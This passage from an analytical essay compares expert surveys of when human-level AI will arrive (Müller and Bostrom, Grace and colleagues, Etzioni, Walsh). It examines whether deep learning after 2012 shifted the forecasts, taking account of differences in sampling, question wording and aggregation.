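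The AGI group is harder to place. Its poll began about ten days after a December conference, so it must have followed NIPS or come very close to it. Its members did technical work and could easily have known about AlexNet. Their median date of 2040 was ten years earlier than the 2050 that Müller and Bostrom cite from the 2011 Oxford poll, but it was the same as the date that participants in a similar conference had given in 2009 for passing the Turing test. Whether AGI researchers' forecasts moved earlier therefore depends on which of these small polls is used as the comparison.

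The two mainstream groups answered during the breakthrough, in April and May 2013. They had had six or seven months to hear about AlexNet, and the news had spread well beyond computer vision. That April, *MIT Technology Review's 10 Breakthrough Technologies of 2013* (Hines, 2013) reproduced the magazine's list for computing researchers, with deep learning as the first entry. But most of the field had not yet changed its methods. The 2013 ImageNet contest, in which the vast majority of entrants used deep networks, did not finish until later that year. A leading researcher in planning or logic could have known about AlexNet in May and still regarded it as a success for computer vision alone.

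The groups that answered later did not give earlier dates. The median was 2048 in November and 2050 in April and May. But Müller and Bostrom polled philosophers first, then Greek AI researchers, then the most-cited authors in the world, so differences between the groups could have hidden a change in either direction. If they had polled similar people each time, the medians would suggest that the news had little effect over those months.

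This uncertain timing tends to make any change in forecasts look smaller. If we treat the polls as predating deep learning, any respondents who had already moved their forecasts to an earlier date by May 2013 reduce the apparent difference from later surveys. Treating the polls as coming after deep learning makes the difference from earlier surveys look smaller, because many respondents had not yet absorbed the news.

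### What respondents thought of neural networks

The question about research approaches provides more direct evidence than the polls' dates. Respondents could tick any number of 17 options. "Deep learning" was not among them, and the nearest option was "artificial neural networks". The omission is unsurprising, since Marcus (2018) recalls in *Deep Learning* that neither the term nor the approach was popular until about the time of AlexNet.

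Cognitive science came first, ticked by 47.9% of respondents. Integrated cognitive architectures, which combine functions such as memory, reasoning and perception in one system, tied for second at 42.0% with algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience. Neural networks came fourth at 39.6%, followed by faster hardware at 37.3% and large datasets at 35.5%. Methods that nobody yet knew got 32.5%.

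Neural networks were therefore a respectable option but not the favorite. The percentages imply that 169 people answered, so cognitive science led neural networks by only about 14 people. Still, respondents did not yet treat neural networks as the obvious route to HLMI, which they probably would have if the breakthrough had already transformed their views.

Anyone who shared Hinton's view of how neural networks would improve had a reason to tick neural networks, large datasets and faster hardware. At most 35.5% of respondents ticked all three, because no more than that ticked large datasets. The share could be far lower, since the published totals do not show which options people ticked together.

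The polls also show no sign that neural networks became more popular as the news spread. Müller and Bostrom found no significant differences between the groups on this question, except that 46% of the AGI group and nobody in TOP100 selected whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a human brain in software. But a moderate change could have gone undetected, because with 43 answers from PT-AI and 29 from TOP100, support for neural networks would have had to differ by more than 20 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

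There are other reasons to be cautious about these answers. Someone could have ticked neural networks because the brain is made of neurons, rather than because of AlexNet. Some respondents also seem to have ticked boxes carelessly or read the options in unexpected ways. About 30 people ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", yet only seven ticked "never" for the 50% date. So at least 23 people who had apparently ruled out every method either named a year by which HLMI was as likely as not or skipped the question.

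Müller and Bostrom also found no relevant correlations between the approaches respondents favored and the dates they gave. Respondents who thought neural networks might contribute the most to HLMI did not expect it noticeably sooner than other respondents did. If deep learning had already begun to bring forecasts forward by the spring of 2013, the change should have appeared first among its supporters. The lack of a correlation doesn't rule out a small effect, especially as the question did not separate new converts from people who had believed in neural networks for decades. But it suggests that, in these polls, optimism about HLMI had more to do with belonging to the AGI community than with confidence in the method that had just won the ImageNet contest.

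## Reading the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers

In 2016, three and a half years after AlexNet, Grace and colleagues ran the first large poll of machine learning researchers, the people closest to deep learning. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061, later than any group's median date in Müller and Bostrom's polls, but a modest change in the wording of the main question moved the forecast by decades. Their answers to questions about recent progress bear more directly on deep learning than the dates do.

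### Who answered

Grace and colleagues invited 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, another leading machine learning conference, and 352 (21%) responded between May 3 and June 28, 2016. Selecting people by publication avoided the main weakness of the AGI conference polls, which had reached people already interested in human-level AI. The invitation offered payment and did not mention the survey's content, so it gave enthusiasts little extra reason to respond.

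Grace and colleagues gave each person a random subset of the questions to keep the survey to about 12 minutes. The people who answered any one question are therefore a random sample of the 352 respondents, but that sample may be much smaller than the full group.

Grace and colleagues also compared public information on respondents and on 399 randomly chosen authors who had not responded. Respondents had started their PhDs an average of 8.6 years earlier and had about 2,700 citations each, compared with 11.1 years and 4,500 citations for the others. Grace and colleagues call these differences small, but they are unlikely to be due to chance. The survey somewhat underrepresents people whose careers began well before 2012, who are the most likely to have had an earlier forecast to revise.

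### When respondents expected HLMI

In this survey, HLMI meant machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider when the machines would be feasible, regardless of when anyone would adopt them.

The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance within nine years, by 2025, and a 50% chance within 45 years. The 10% figure is an average, so a few very confident people can produce it even if the typical researcher disagrees. If one respondent in ten were certain of HLMI within nine years and the rest were certain it would take longer, the average would also be 10%. Among respondents who named dates, the median for a 10% chance was 15 years.

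According to a 2017 post on the blog Slate Star Codex, several respondents were practically certain of human-level AI by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100. Few seem to have realized how much they disagreed. AI Impacts reported that more than half guessed their view of the timing differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher's.

### The 77-year gap

Grace and colleagues asked a smaller random group about full automation of labor, when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122 years, or by 2138, which is 77 years after the 50% date for HLMI.

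These dates are in the wrong order. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and full automation should arrive no later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the second group is unlikely to have been more pessimistic by chance. The wording, or the questions that came before it, must have changed the answers.

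Before they were asked about full automation, respondents in the second group gave dates for four occupations. They then thought of an occupation they expected to be among the last that machines could do, and gave a date for it. The table shows AI Impacts' median answers from people who named dates, in years from 2016.

| Event | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 5 | 10 | 20 |
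| Retail salesperson | 5 | 13.5 | 20 |
| Surgeon | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| AI researcher | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| An occupation among the last | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Full automation of labor | 50 | 90 | 200 |
| HLMI | 15 | 40 | 100 |

Together, the medians imply that machines will do every task ten years before they can do the job of an AI researcher. They also imply that full automation will come before one of the last occupations is automated, which is impossible. This may be a simple error, since the paper gives 100 years for full automation instead of 90. The contrast between HLMI and full automation was even greater among people who answered the fixed-year version, which tended to produce later forecasts. Their median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation.

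Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), found that the gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2022 and 2023 surveys. They do not know the cause but suggest several possibilities. One is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This probably explains little of the gap. On the median answers, HLMI had a 90% chance of arriving within 100 years if nothing disrupted science. To lower that to 50%, roughly the figure for full automation, respondents would have had to expect about a 44% chance of a disruption severe enough to prevent HLMI in that time.

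Another possibility is that the questions about particular occupations made people think of obstacles. A researcher who has just tried to name the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than one who has thought about "every task" in the abstract. It isn't clear which answer is better, because someone thinking in the abstract may overlook real difficulties, while someone thinking of the hardest job may give too much weight to one extreme case.

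Respondents may also have seen tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply. Outright misreading is less likely, because the survey team tested its questions on people who explained aloud how they understood them, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

Whatever the cause, many respondents can't have had firm beliefs about the date. Anyone with a settled view of when machines would outperform people at all work should have given similar answers to both questions. A third of respondents said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about when HLMI would arrive, and 39% said "a lot" or "a great deal". The FAQ recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

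If wording can move a forecast by 77 years, a difference of ten or twenty years between this survey and an earlier, differently worded poll is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind. Surveys that repeat the same wording could still reveal a trend, because the wording should have much the same effect each time.

### Region, seniority and citations

The largest difference between groups of respondents was regional. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. For China and the United States, the two countries with the most respondents, the figures were 28 and 76 years. Many of the Asian respondents had since moved to other continents.

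Respondents from Asia and North America agreed about some nearer events. Both groups expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers in between 10 and 11 years. For full automation, the Asian forecast was 104 years and the North American forecast was 169, so the second wording added at least 70 years in each region.

The regional gap is hard to attribute to deep learning, because all the respondents had published at the same two conferences and had presumably seen much the same results. But the gap could easily distort comparisons over time if the share of respondents who studied in Asia differed between surveys.

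Seniority and citations made no clear difference to the forecasts. Grace and colleagues ran a regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. Researchers one standard deviation above average in seniority gave horizons about 10% longer, but the uncertainty ranged from 15% shorter to 42% longer. For citations, the estimate was about 10% shorter, with a similarly wide range. The survey therefore rules out a very strong effect of seniority but not a moderate one.

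If deep learning had made newcomers optimistic while senior researchers kept their previous views, the senior researchers should have given later dates. The lack of a clear difference could mean that senior researchers had revised their forecasts to match those of newcomers, or that deep learning had little effect on either group's forecasts.

### Was progress speeding up?

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how long they had worked in their main research area, and whether it had progressed faster in the first or second half of that time. Of the roughly 110 people who answered, 67% chose the second half and 10% the first according to the paper's text, or 65% and 11% according to one of its tables. The paper describes the question as one about machine learning in general, but the questionnaire asked about each person's own area, such as speech recognition or optimization.

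The median respondent had worked in the field for six years. For someone who started in 2010, the second half of that time began in 2013, just as researchers were adopting deep learning. For people with more than about seven years' experience, AlexNet fell in the second half, though a 20-year veteran's second half also included the six years before it. Only people who started after AlexNet were comparing two periods that both followed the breakthrough. Most respondents were therefore comparing a period mainly before deep learning spread with one that included its spread, and two-thirds thought progress was faster in the later period.

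This is good evidence that researchers noticed a change, but some of them might have given the same answer without deep learning, because people may remember recent advances better than older ones. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that 56% and 60% again chose the second half in the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Progress was also rapid in those years, so the repeated answer could reflect real acceleration, better recall of recent advances, or both.

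Hanson's informal interviews show a similar pattern in a very small sample. In AI Impacts' early summary, only one of the six experts who commented on the pace of progress thought it was speeding up. By 2017 Hanson had spoken to about 15 experts, and four of the nine who commented thought so, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*. If the nine include the original six, all three of the later experts thought progress was speeding up.

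### Extrapolating from respondents' own experience

Grace and colleagues also asked a version of Hanson's main question. Respondents estimated how far their own area had moved toward human-level ability since they joined it, rather than over a fixed 20 years.

AI Impacts used 107 of these answers to calculate when each area would reach human level if progress continued at the same average pace. It counted the years from 2020, but the table starts from 2016, when people answered.

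| Time in the area | Answers | Median implied date | Years from 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 107 | 2056 | 40 |
| Less than 10 years | 69 | 2044 | 28 |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 2106 | 90 |
| 20 years or more | 8 | 2162 | 146 |

Respondents' experience made a large difference to their answers, as we would expect if progress had recently sped up. For example, a subfield might have been 100 steps from human level in 1996, then taken one step a year until 2012 and four steps a year from then until 2016, leaving 68 steps. Two researchers who agree on this history could still give very different dates if each extrapolates from the progress made since they joined. One who joined in 1996 has seen an average of 1.6 steps a year, which implies more than 42 further years, while one who joined in 2012 has seen four steps a year, which implies 17.

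Another explanation AI Impacts considers is that newer researchers overestimate how much progress they have seen. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right. The newcomers' 28 years was the better extrapolation if the recent pace was typical of what would follow, but the veterans' longer average was safer if deep learning had produced a temporary burst.

The overall extrapolation of 40 years equals the median respondents gave when asked directly about HLMI, but this is probably a coincidence. The extrapolated horizons for newer and more experienced researchers are 62 years apart, while seniority had no clear effect on their direct forecasts. Respondents do not seem to have reached their HLMI dates by projecting the progress they had seen, so even those who had noticed deep learning's acceleration may not have accounted for it in their forecasts.

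Respondents who named machine learning or deep learning as their area implied a date of 2052, compared with 2064 for those who named something narrower, such as robotics. The difference is hard to interpret because AI Impacts gives the group sizes as 69 and 70, which add up to more than the 107 answers it used. Either at least one figure is wrong or some people were in both groups.

Hanson's own interviews imply a much later date, 2392. Part of the difference is due to experience, since he asked only people who had worked in their subfield for at least 20 years. His experts also came from areas such as analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which the 2016 survey did not include and which had gained less from deep learning than image or speech recognition.

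### What drove progress

Grace and colleagues wanted to know how much AI progress had depended on computing power, data and other inputs. They gave each respondent three of five hypothetical changes to the previous decade and asked how much less AI capabilities would have advanced under each.

| Imagined change over the decade | Answers | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 71 | 30% |
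| Computing costs fall by a factor of 5 instead of 20 | 64 | 50% |
| Half as much effort on training data | 71 | 40% |
| Half as much funding | 68 | 40% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 59 | 50% |

Respondents gave cheaper computing as much credit as better algorithms, and data almost as much. They thought scale had contributed a lot, but had not concluded that it explained all the progress. The percentages add up to 210%, so they are not shares of progress. The causes overlap because funding pays for both computers and researchers, and a new algorithm may be useless without enough data to train it.

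The ranking is less reliable than it looks. The imagined changes were not equally severe, since computing would have ended the decade four times as expensive. People may also have been influenced by the questionnaire's sample answers, which were 75% and 20% for the computing question but only 20% for the data question.

These answers concern the past. A researcher could believe that cheap computing drove the progress from 2006 to 2016 and still expect HLMI to be distant, because they thought computing prices would fall more slowly or HLMI would require new ideas.

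### Respondents with no earlier forecast

This survey is hard to use for detecting changes of mind because the median respondent had been in the field for only six years, which means about half had entered it in 2010 or later. Someone who started a PhD in 2010 was still a student when AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012, and someone who started in 2013 may have chosen the field because of that win. Many of these people had not formed a considered forecast before the breakthrough, so they had none to revise.

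Some respondents were more experienced. Of the 107 people in AI Impacts' extrapolation, 38 had worked in their area for at least ten years. But they were asked for their current forecasts, not for what they had expected in 2011. Later surveys, including the 2019 survey of a similar population in *Forecasting AI Progress*, can't supply those earlier forecasts either.

Deep learning could also have moved the average forecast earlier by attracting people to the field who expected HLMI soon. But seniority was only weakly related to the dates respondents gave, which suggests that this had not happened on a large scale by 2016.

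### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, polled more established researchers in March 2016. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent his single question to 193 of its fellows. AAAI generally honors fellows for at least ten years of significant work, so most of them must have been in the field well before AlexNet. Hinton was among those who replied, according to Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017).

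Etzioni asked when "we will achieve Superintelligence", which he defined, following Bostrom, as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 fellows who answered (a 41% response rate), none chose the next 10 years, six chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years and 20 chose "never". Etzioni described 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and presented the results as evidence that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity.

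Allan Dafoe, one of the researchers behind the machine learning survey, and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that Etzioni had not asked about threats. Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" and was still worried. They also argued that the results agreed with Müller and Bostrom's, since more than half of the most-cited researchers had put even a 50% chance of human-level AI more than 25 years away. They added that Etzioni could as easily have written that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. In a short response, Etzioni apologized for quoting a personal insult to Bostrom but did not answer the objection about the 25-year category.

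Dafoe and Russell were right that the poll did not contradict the earlier ones. The category "more than 25 years" covers both 2045 and 2500, and even a fellow who saw a 40% chance of superintelligence within 25 years could reasonably have chosen it. The poll shows that few established researchers thought superintelligence likely by about 2041, even after more than three years of success with deep learning. Without an earlier poll of the same fellows, we can't tell whether they had previously expected superintelligence even later.

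### Walsh's 2017 survey

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, thought recent advances in deep learning might have brought forecasts forward since Müller and Bostrom's polls. He also suspected that researchers outside AGI would be more cautious than those polls suggested. In January and February 2017, he put Müller and Bostrom's HLMI question, with the same definition, to a larger group of mainstream researchers.

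The median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2061 among 200 AI researchers and 2065 among 101 robotics researchers. Walsh recruited the AI researchers from authors at two general AI conferences, held in 2011 and 2015, so some of them were publishing before AlexNet. The median was 2039 among a third group, 548 readers of the news site *The Conversation*, who reached the survey through an article about an AI program that had just beaten leading poker players.

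The experts' dates support Walsh's second expectation but not his first. Even the two mainstream groups in Müller and Bostrom's polls had given 2050, so researchers using the same definition in 2017 expected HLMI about a decade later than that, despite deep learning. The exact figures deserve little weight, however, because Walsh's answer choices jumped from 2050 to 2075 and he estimated the median by interpolation. A result of 2061 means only that the middle answer fell between those two dates.

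The order of his questions may also have affected the forecasts. Before asking about HLMI, he asked respondents whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation within two decades. If thinking about particular jobs makes people more cautious, as it may have in the machine learning survey, this order could explain part of the difference from Müller and Bostrom's polls.

Grace and colleagues cite Walsh's survey as evidence that their results hold beyond machine learning, because their median of 2057 is close to his 2061 and 2065. They describe his question as almost identical to theirs, but he asked about most professions and they asked about every task. By their own reasoning, his easier standard should have produced earlier dates. Either respondents paid little attention to the definitions, or Walsh's respondents were more cautious and their caution happened to offset the easier standard.

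## Comparing the surveys on equal terms

Judging by the headline dates, deep learning seems to have made experts expect human-level AI later. Müller and Bostrom's respondents in 2012–2013 gave a combined median date of 2040 for HLMI, 27 years away. The machine learning researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2016 gave 2061, 45 years away. Katja Grace, who led the 2016 survey, wrote for AI Impacts that the later date seemed surprising given machine learning's progress since the previous survey.

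Most of the 21-year gap comes from differences in whom the surveys reached, how they asked for forecasts, how they combined the answers and how they defined HLMI. We can correct for the first three fairly well, but not for the definition.

### Choosing similar respondents

The combined date of 2040 is the same as the AGI group's median, and the 2016 survey had no comparable group of AGI enthusiasts. Walsh noticed that Müller and Bostrom's respondents as a whole had answered more like his non-experts, who were readers of *The Conversation*, than like his AI and robotics experts. The non-experts' median dates were 2026 for a 10% chance of HLMI and 2039 for a 50% chance, compared with 2022 and 2040 for Müller and Bostrom's combined group.

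The TOP100 group, made up of the most-cited AI authors, is the closest match to the 2016 respondents because its members worked mostly on technical AI. Their median date was 2050, which cuts the gap to 11 years. The Greek researchers' median was also 2050, so pooling the two groups would raise the number of answers from 29 to 55 without changing the median.

The match is still rough because, with only 29 answers, the true median for authors of this kind could plausibly lie anywhere between the ninth-earliest and the ninth-latest answer. If the answers were as spread out as in the 2011 Oxford poll, where the middle half of answers fell between 2040 and 2080, that range would cover most of those forty years.

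The two groups also came from different places. Müller and Bostrom say the United States was strongly represented in TOP100, though they give no figure. In 2016 only about a quarter of the respondents had been undergraduates in North America. That quarter expected HLMI in 74 years, compared with 45 for the whole sample. If the 2016 sample had been as heavily American as TOP100, it would probably have given a date later than 2061. The difference in age matters less, because seniority had no clear effect on the 2016 forecasts.

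### Asking for years or for probabilities

Müller and Bostrom used only the fixed-probability question. Grace and colleagues put that question to half of their respondents and gave the other half a fixed-year question about the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. (They had meant to ask about 50 years, but a typo changed it to 40.)

The form of the question should make no difference. A person's forecast is a curve of the probability of HLMI rising over time, and respondents give three points on it under either form. Someone who sees a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years should answer "40 years" when asked how long it will take for the chance to reach 50%, and "50%" when asked for the chance within 40 years.

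The 2016 respondents' forecasts differed depending on whether they gave years or probabilities. Those who gave years had a median of 40 years until a 50% chance of human-level AI, but those who gave probabilities put the median chance within 40 years at only 30%.

Grace and colleagues estimated the size of the effect with a regression on the natural logarithm of each person's horizon. The coefficient for the fixed-probability form, in which people named years, was −0.34. Raising *e* to that power gives about 0.71, so these people gave horizons about 29% shorter than people who gave probabilities. The standard error of 0.17 leaves a wide range, from about half as long to almost no difference.

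Because the effect is a ratio, it changes long forecasts by more years than short ones. For a man who studied in Asia and had average seniority and citations, the regression implies a horizon of 27 years on the fixed-probability form and 38 on the fixed-year form. For a similar man who studied in North America, it implies 78 and 110 years.

Later surveys found the same effect. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a coefficient of −0.57 for 2019 and describes the fixed-probability horizons as 57% shorter. The correct figure is 43%, because the coefficient is logarithmic and *e* to the power of −0.57 is about 0.57, which makes the horizons 57% as long. For 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report a fixed-probability horizon of 17 years and a fixed-year horizon of 34.

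The effect was weaker for the narrow milestones in the 2016 survey. AI Impacts published median answers to both forms of the question for all 32 milestones. The fixed-year answers imply a later date for 23, about the same date for six and an earlier date for three, including transcribing speech. The form of the question seems to matter most when the event is distant and hard to picture.

Nobody knows which form produces more accurate forecasts. The difference may arise because people hesitate to give a high probability to a remarkable event by a definite date but readily name a round number of years. The comparison with 2013 only requires using the same form both times, whichever is more accurate.

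The relevant figure for 2016 is therefore the fixed-probability median of 40 years, or 2056. AI Impacts uses 2056 in its list of surveys. The figure of 2057 that appears elsewhere comes from Grace's 2017 post, which probably counts the 40 years from 2017.

The regression offers a rough check on this figure. In 2023 the combined horizon of 24 years was about 1.4 times the fixed-probability horizon, and the fixed-year horizon was about 1.4 times the combined one. If the combined forecast of 45 years in 2016 was also proportionally midway between the two forms, a ratio of 0.71 between the fixed-probability and fixed-year horizons would imply about 38 years for the fixed-probability form and 53 for the fixed-year form. The 38-year estimate is close to the median answer of 40.

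### Combining the answers

Müller and Bostrom took the median answer in each group. Grace and colleagues used a longer procedure, partly because they had to combine years from half their respondents with probabilities from the other half.

They first turned each person's three answers into a complete curve using the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at 0% and rise toward 100%. One number sets the curve's shape and another stretches or compresses it in time. They chose both numbers to minimize the squared gaps between the curve and the person's answers.

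A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't match three answers exactly. For example, a person might give HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 15 years, 50% within 40 and 90% within 100. A gamma curve that matches the 50% answer and comes close to the others reaches 10% after about 13 years and 90% after about 93. Every gamma curve also approaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent the view that HLMI may never arrive.

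Grace and colleagues then averaged everyone's probabilities for each future year. An invented example with three researchers shows how the average can differ from the median:

| | Within 10 years | Within 40 years | Within 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 20% | 80% | 97% |
| Moderate | 5% | 50% | 85% |
| Skeptic | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Average | 8% | 45% | 66% |
| Median | 5% | 50% | 85% |

The optimist's forecast raises the average above the median in the early years, and the skeptic's keeps it below the median later on. The average therefore rises more gradually than the median, reaching a 10% chance earlier and a 90% chance much later, though the two methods give fairly similar dates for 50%.

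Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found this pattern when he reanalyzed the 2023 survey for AI Impacts. He also tested whether the choice of curve mattered. For some respondents, the gamma curve fitted two answers well but the third poorly. One respondent gave HLMI a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. When Adamczewski instead used flexible curves that passed through every answer, the combined forecast barely changed, probably because most of the gamma curves had fitted acceptably.

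Other choices changed the results far more:

| Method, applied to the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of gamma curves, HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Average of gamma curves, full automation of labor | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Median of flexible curves, both questions together | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The same survey can give a median date of 2047 or 2073, depending on the analysis. Nearly all of the 26-year difference comes from Adamczewski's decision to treat HLMI and full automation of labor as two wordings of one question and give them equal weight. When he analyzed each question separately, his method gave much the same 50% dates as the original method. He chose the median over the average mainly for convenience and had very little confidence that it was better.

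The effect on the 2016 date is similarly small. *Forecasting AI Progress* reanalyzed the 2016 answers by taking the median of the two numbers that define each person's gamma curve, and got 2058 instead of 2061. Minor changes to the code and data cleaning also shifted the 2022 survey's result from 2059 to 2060.

Comparing the surveys by their median fixed-probability answers avoids these complications because it requires no curves. One small difference remains, because Müller and Bostrom's medians leave out the seven people who ticked "never" for the 50% date. Even if all seven were in TOP100, counting "never" as later than any year would move that group's median only three or four places down the list of named years.

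### The harder definition

Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as AI that could carry out most human professions, while the 2016 definition covered every task. Grace and colleagues chose the stricter wording partly because they worried that people had taken earlier definitions to mean a fairly low level of performance.

Müller and Bostrom's older definition of HLMI may be harder to meet in one respect, because it requires a single machine intelligence that can do most professions, while thousands of specialized machines could together satisfy the 2016 wording. But the 2016 respondents probably paid more attention to the difference between "most" and "every", so their date is likely to be later than the one they would have given under the older definition.

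Nobody has measured how much later forecasts are under one definition of human-level AI than under the other. That would require giving the two definitions to randomly chosen halves of one sample, as Grace and colleagues did with the two forms of the question. The existing evidence is indirect and conflicting.

The 2016 answers about particular jobs suggest that the definition could matter a great deal. The median horizon was 13.5 years for retail salespeople, 30 for surgeons and 100 for one of the last occupations expected to be automated. The horizon for HLMI was 40 years. The easier standard, that machines can do most professions, would be met about ten years sooner than HLMI if it were met when machines could do a surgeon's job, and about 18 years sooner if it were met midway between the dates for salespeople and surgeons.

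Other surveys suggest that the definition hardly matters. The AI researchers Walsh surveyed gave a later date for the easier definition than Grace and colleagues' respondents gave for the harder one. In 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* asked new respondents when machines would do just 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. Their combined forecast was 2060, compared with 2058 for the stricter 2016 definition when analyzed the same way.

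But these comparisons involve different people, so they can't rule out a substantial effect. The harder definition plausibly made the 2016 date zero to 20 years later.

### What remains of the gap

| Comparison | 2012–2013 | 2016 | Change in date | Change in horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline figures | 2040 | 2061 | 21 years later | 18 years longer |
| TOP100 instead of all groups | 2050 | 2061 | 11 years later | 8 years longer |
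| Median fixed-probability answer for both | 2050 | 2056 | 6 years later | 3 years longer |
| Same definition, if the harder one added 10 years | 2050 | 2046 | 4 years earlier | 7 years shorter |
| Same definition, if the harder one added 20 years | 2050 | 2036 | 14 years earlier | 17 years shorter |

Before adjusting for the definition of HLMI, the horizon was 37 years in 2013 and 40 in 2016. Even this small difference may come from rounding, since people tend to choose round numbers whether asked for a calendar year or a number of years. Someone who thought HLMI was about 40 years away might have written "2050" in 2013 and "40" in 2016. The corrected figures are therefore not evidence that deep learning made experts more pessimistic.

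The surveys don't show that experts became more optimistic either. If the harder definition added no years to the forecast, the date moved six years later. If it added 20, the date moved 14 years earlier. Ten years of sampling error in either direction is a modest allowance for a poll with 29 answers, and it widens the range to between about 16 years later and about 24 years earlier. The larger share of Americans in TOP100 could extend the later end of the range.

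Within this range, a change of a few years in either direction is more plausible than a large one. A big move toward earlier dates would require the definition to have had a strong effect, and Walsh's results count against that. His survey is in some ways the best comparison, because he repeated Müller and Bostrom's question and reported medians. All his experts' dates were later than those of TOP100:

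| Chance of HLMI | TOP100, 2013 | AI researchers, 2017 | Robotics researchers, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2035 | 2033 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2061 | 2065 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2109 | 2118 |

Some of this difference comes from Walsh's answer choices. Müller and Bostrom's respondents could pick any year, but the earliest choice Walsh offered was 2025, so none of his respondents could give a 10% date as early as TOP100's median of 2024. His median dates for a 90% chance fall in the open-ended category "after 2100", so the exact years depend on how he estimated them. Even so, more than half of the experts in each of his groups put the 90% date after 2100, while the median in TOP100 was 2070.

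Walsh asked about occupations first, which may also have made his respondents more cautious. In the 2016 survey, the question about full automation of labor also followed questions about occupations, and its median fixed-probability answer was 50 years later than the one for HLMI. An effect a quarter of that size would account for the whole 11-year difference between TOP100 and Walsh's AI researchers. Walsh's survey therefore makes a large shift toward earlier dates less likely, but it does not establish that researchers had become more pessimistic.

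### Crediting a change to 2012

Even if the forecasts had clearly shifted to earlier dates, it would be hard to attribute the change to the ImageNet result. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program DeepMind built with deep neural networks, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Grace and colleagues opened their survey about seven weeks later, on May 3. Some respondents may have been reacting more to the Go match than to the 2012 ImageNet result.

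AlphaGo was itself a product of deep learning. If deep learning as a whole changed forecasts, then AlphaGo is part of the cause, along with the deep network that learned to play Atari games and many other results from those years. But a change that came only after AlphaGo would count against the narrower claim that researchers saw the importance of deep learning in 2012 and revised their forecasts accordingly.

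Public debate, as well as technical results, may have changed forecasts between the surveys. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and prompted wide public debate about advanced AI, which may have led some researchers to consider the date of human-level AI seriously for the first time. Their forecasts could have moved in either direction, even if their views on neural networks stayed the same.

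Changes in the field's membership also make the surveys harder to compare. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. If both groups kept these forecasts but the first group's share of a survey rose by 20 percentage points at the second's expense, the average time to HLMI would fall by about nine years, although nobody had changed their mind. Such a fall would not show that established researchers had learned anything from the breakthrough.

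The comparison also misses any researchers who revised their forecasts immediately, because TOP100 did not answer until May 2013.

More detailed data could have helped separate these causes. If AlexNet changed people's forecasts, researchers in computer vision should have changed theirs sooner and by more than researchers in planning or logic. But Grace and colleagues broke down their HLMI forecasts by region, seniority and citations, not by research area. Yearly polls of a similar group would have shown whether forecasts shifted soon after October 2012, gradually, or only after AlphaGo, but nobody conducted them.

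Even when two surveys are much easier to compare, it is difficult to tell what caused a change in their forecasts. Between 2022 and 2023, with the wording unchanged, the combined HLMI date moved 13 years earlier. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues note that the year had brought ChatGPT, GPT-4 and several rival systems, as well as two widely publicized letters about AI's dangers and new government interest in regulation. Their surveys don't show how much each event contributed to the change.

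The small change in the forecasts doesn't show that deep learning had no effect, either. Without deep learning, researchers might have become discouraged by slow progress and given dates well after 2056. In that case, deep learning would have kept the forecast roughly where it was. Two surveys can't show whether this happened or researchers ignored the breakthrough, because the median date would be about the same in either case.

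## Following the same researchers over time

Asking the same people twice shows whether they changed their minds, whereas a difference between surveys of different people may only reflect who answered. One research team questioned respondents to the 2016 survey again and found no shift toward earlier dates by 2019. The 2016 survey came four years after AlexNet, so evidence on the breakthrough's effect has to come from individuals who gave a forecast around 2012 and discussed the subject again later.

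### What a second answer adds

Suppose one researcher expects HLMI in 2035 and another expects it in 2090. If only the first answers one survey and only the second answers the next, the forecast seems to move 55 years later, even if neither has changed their mind. If both answer both surveys, any change in the forecast comes from changes in their own views.

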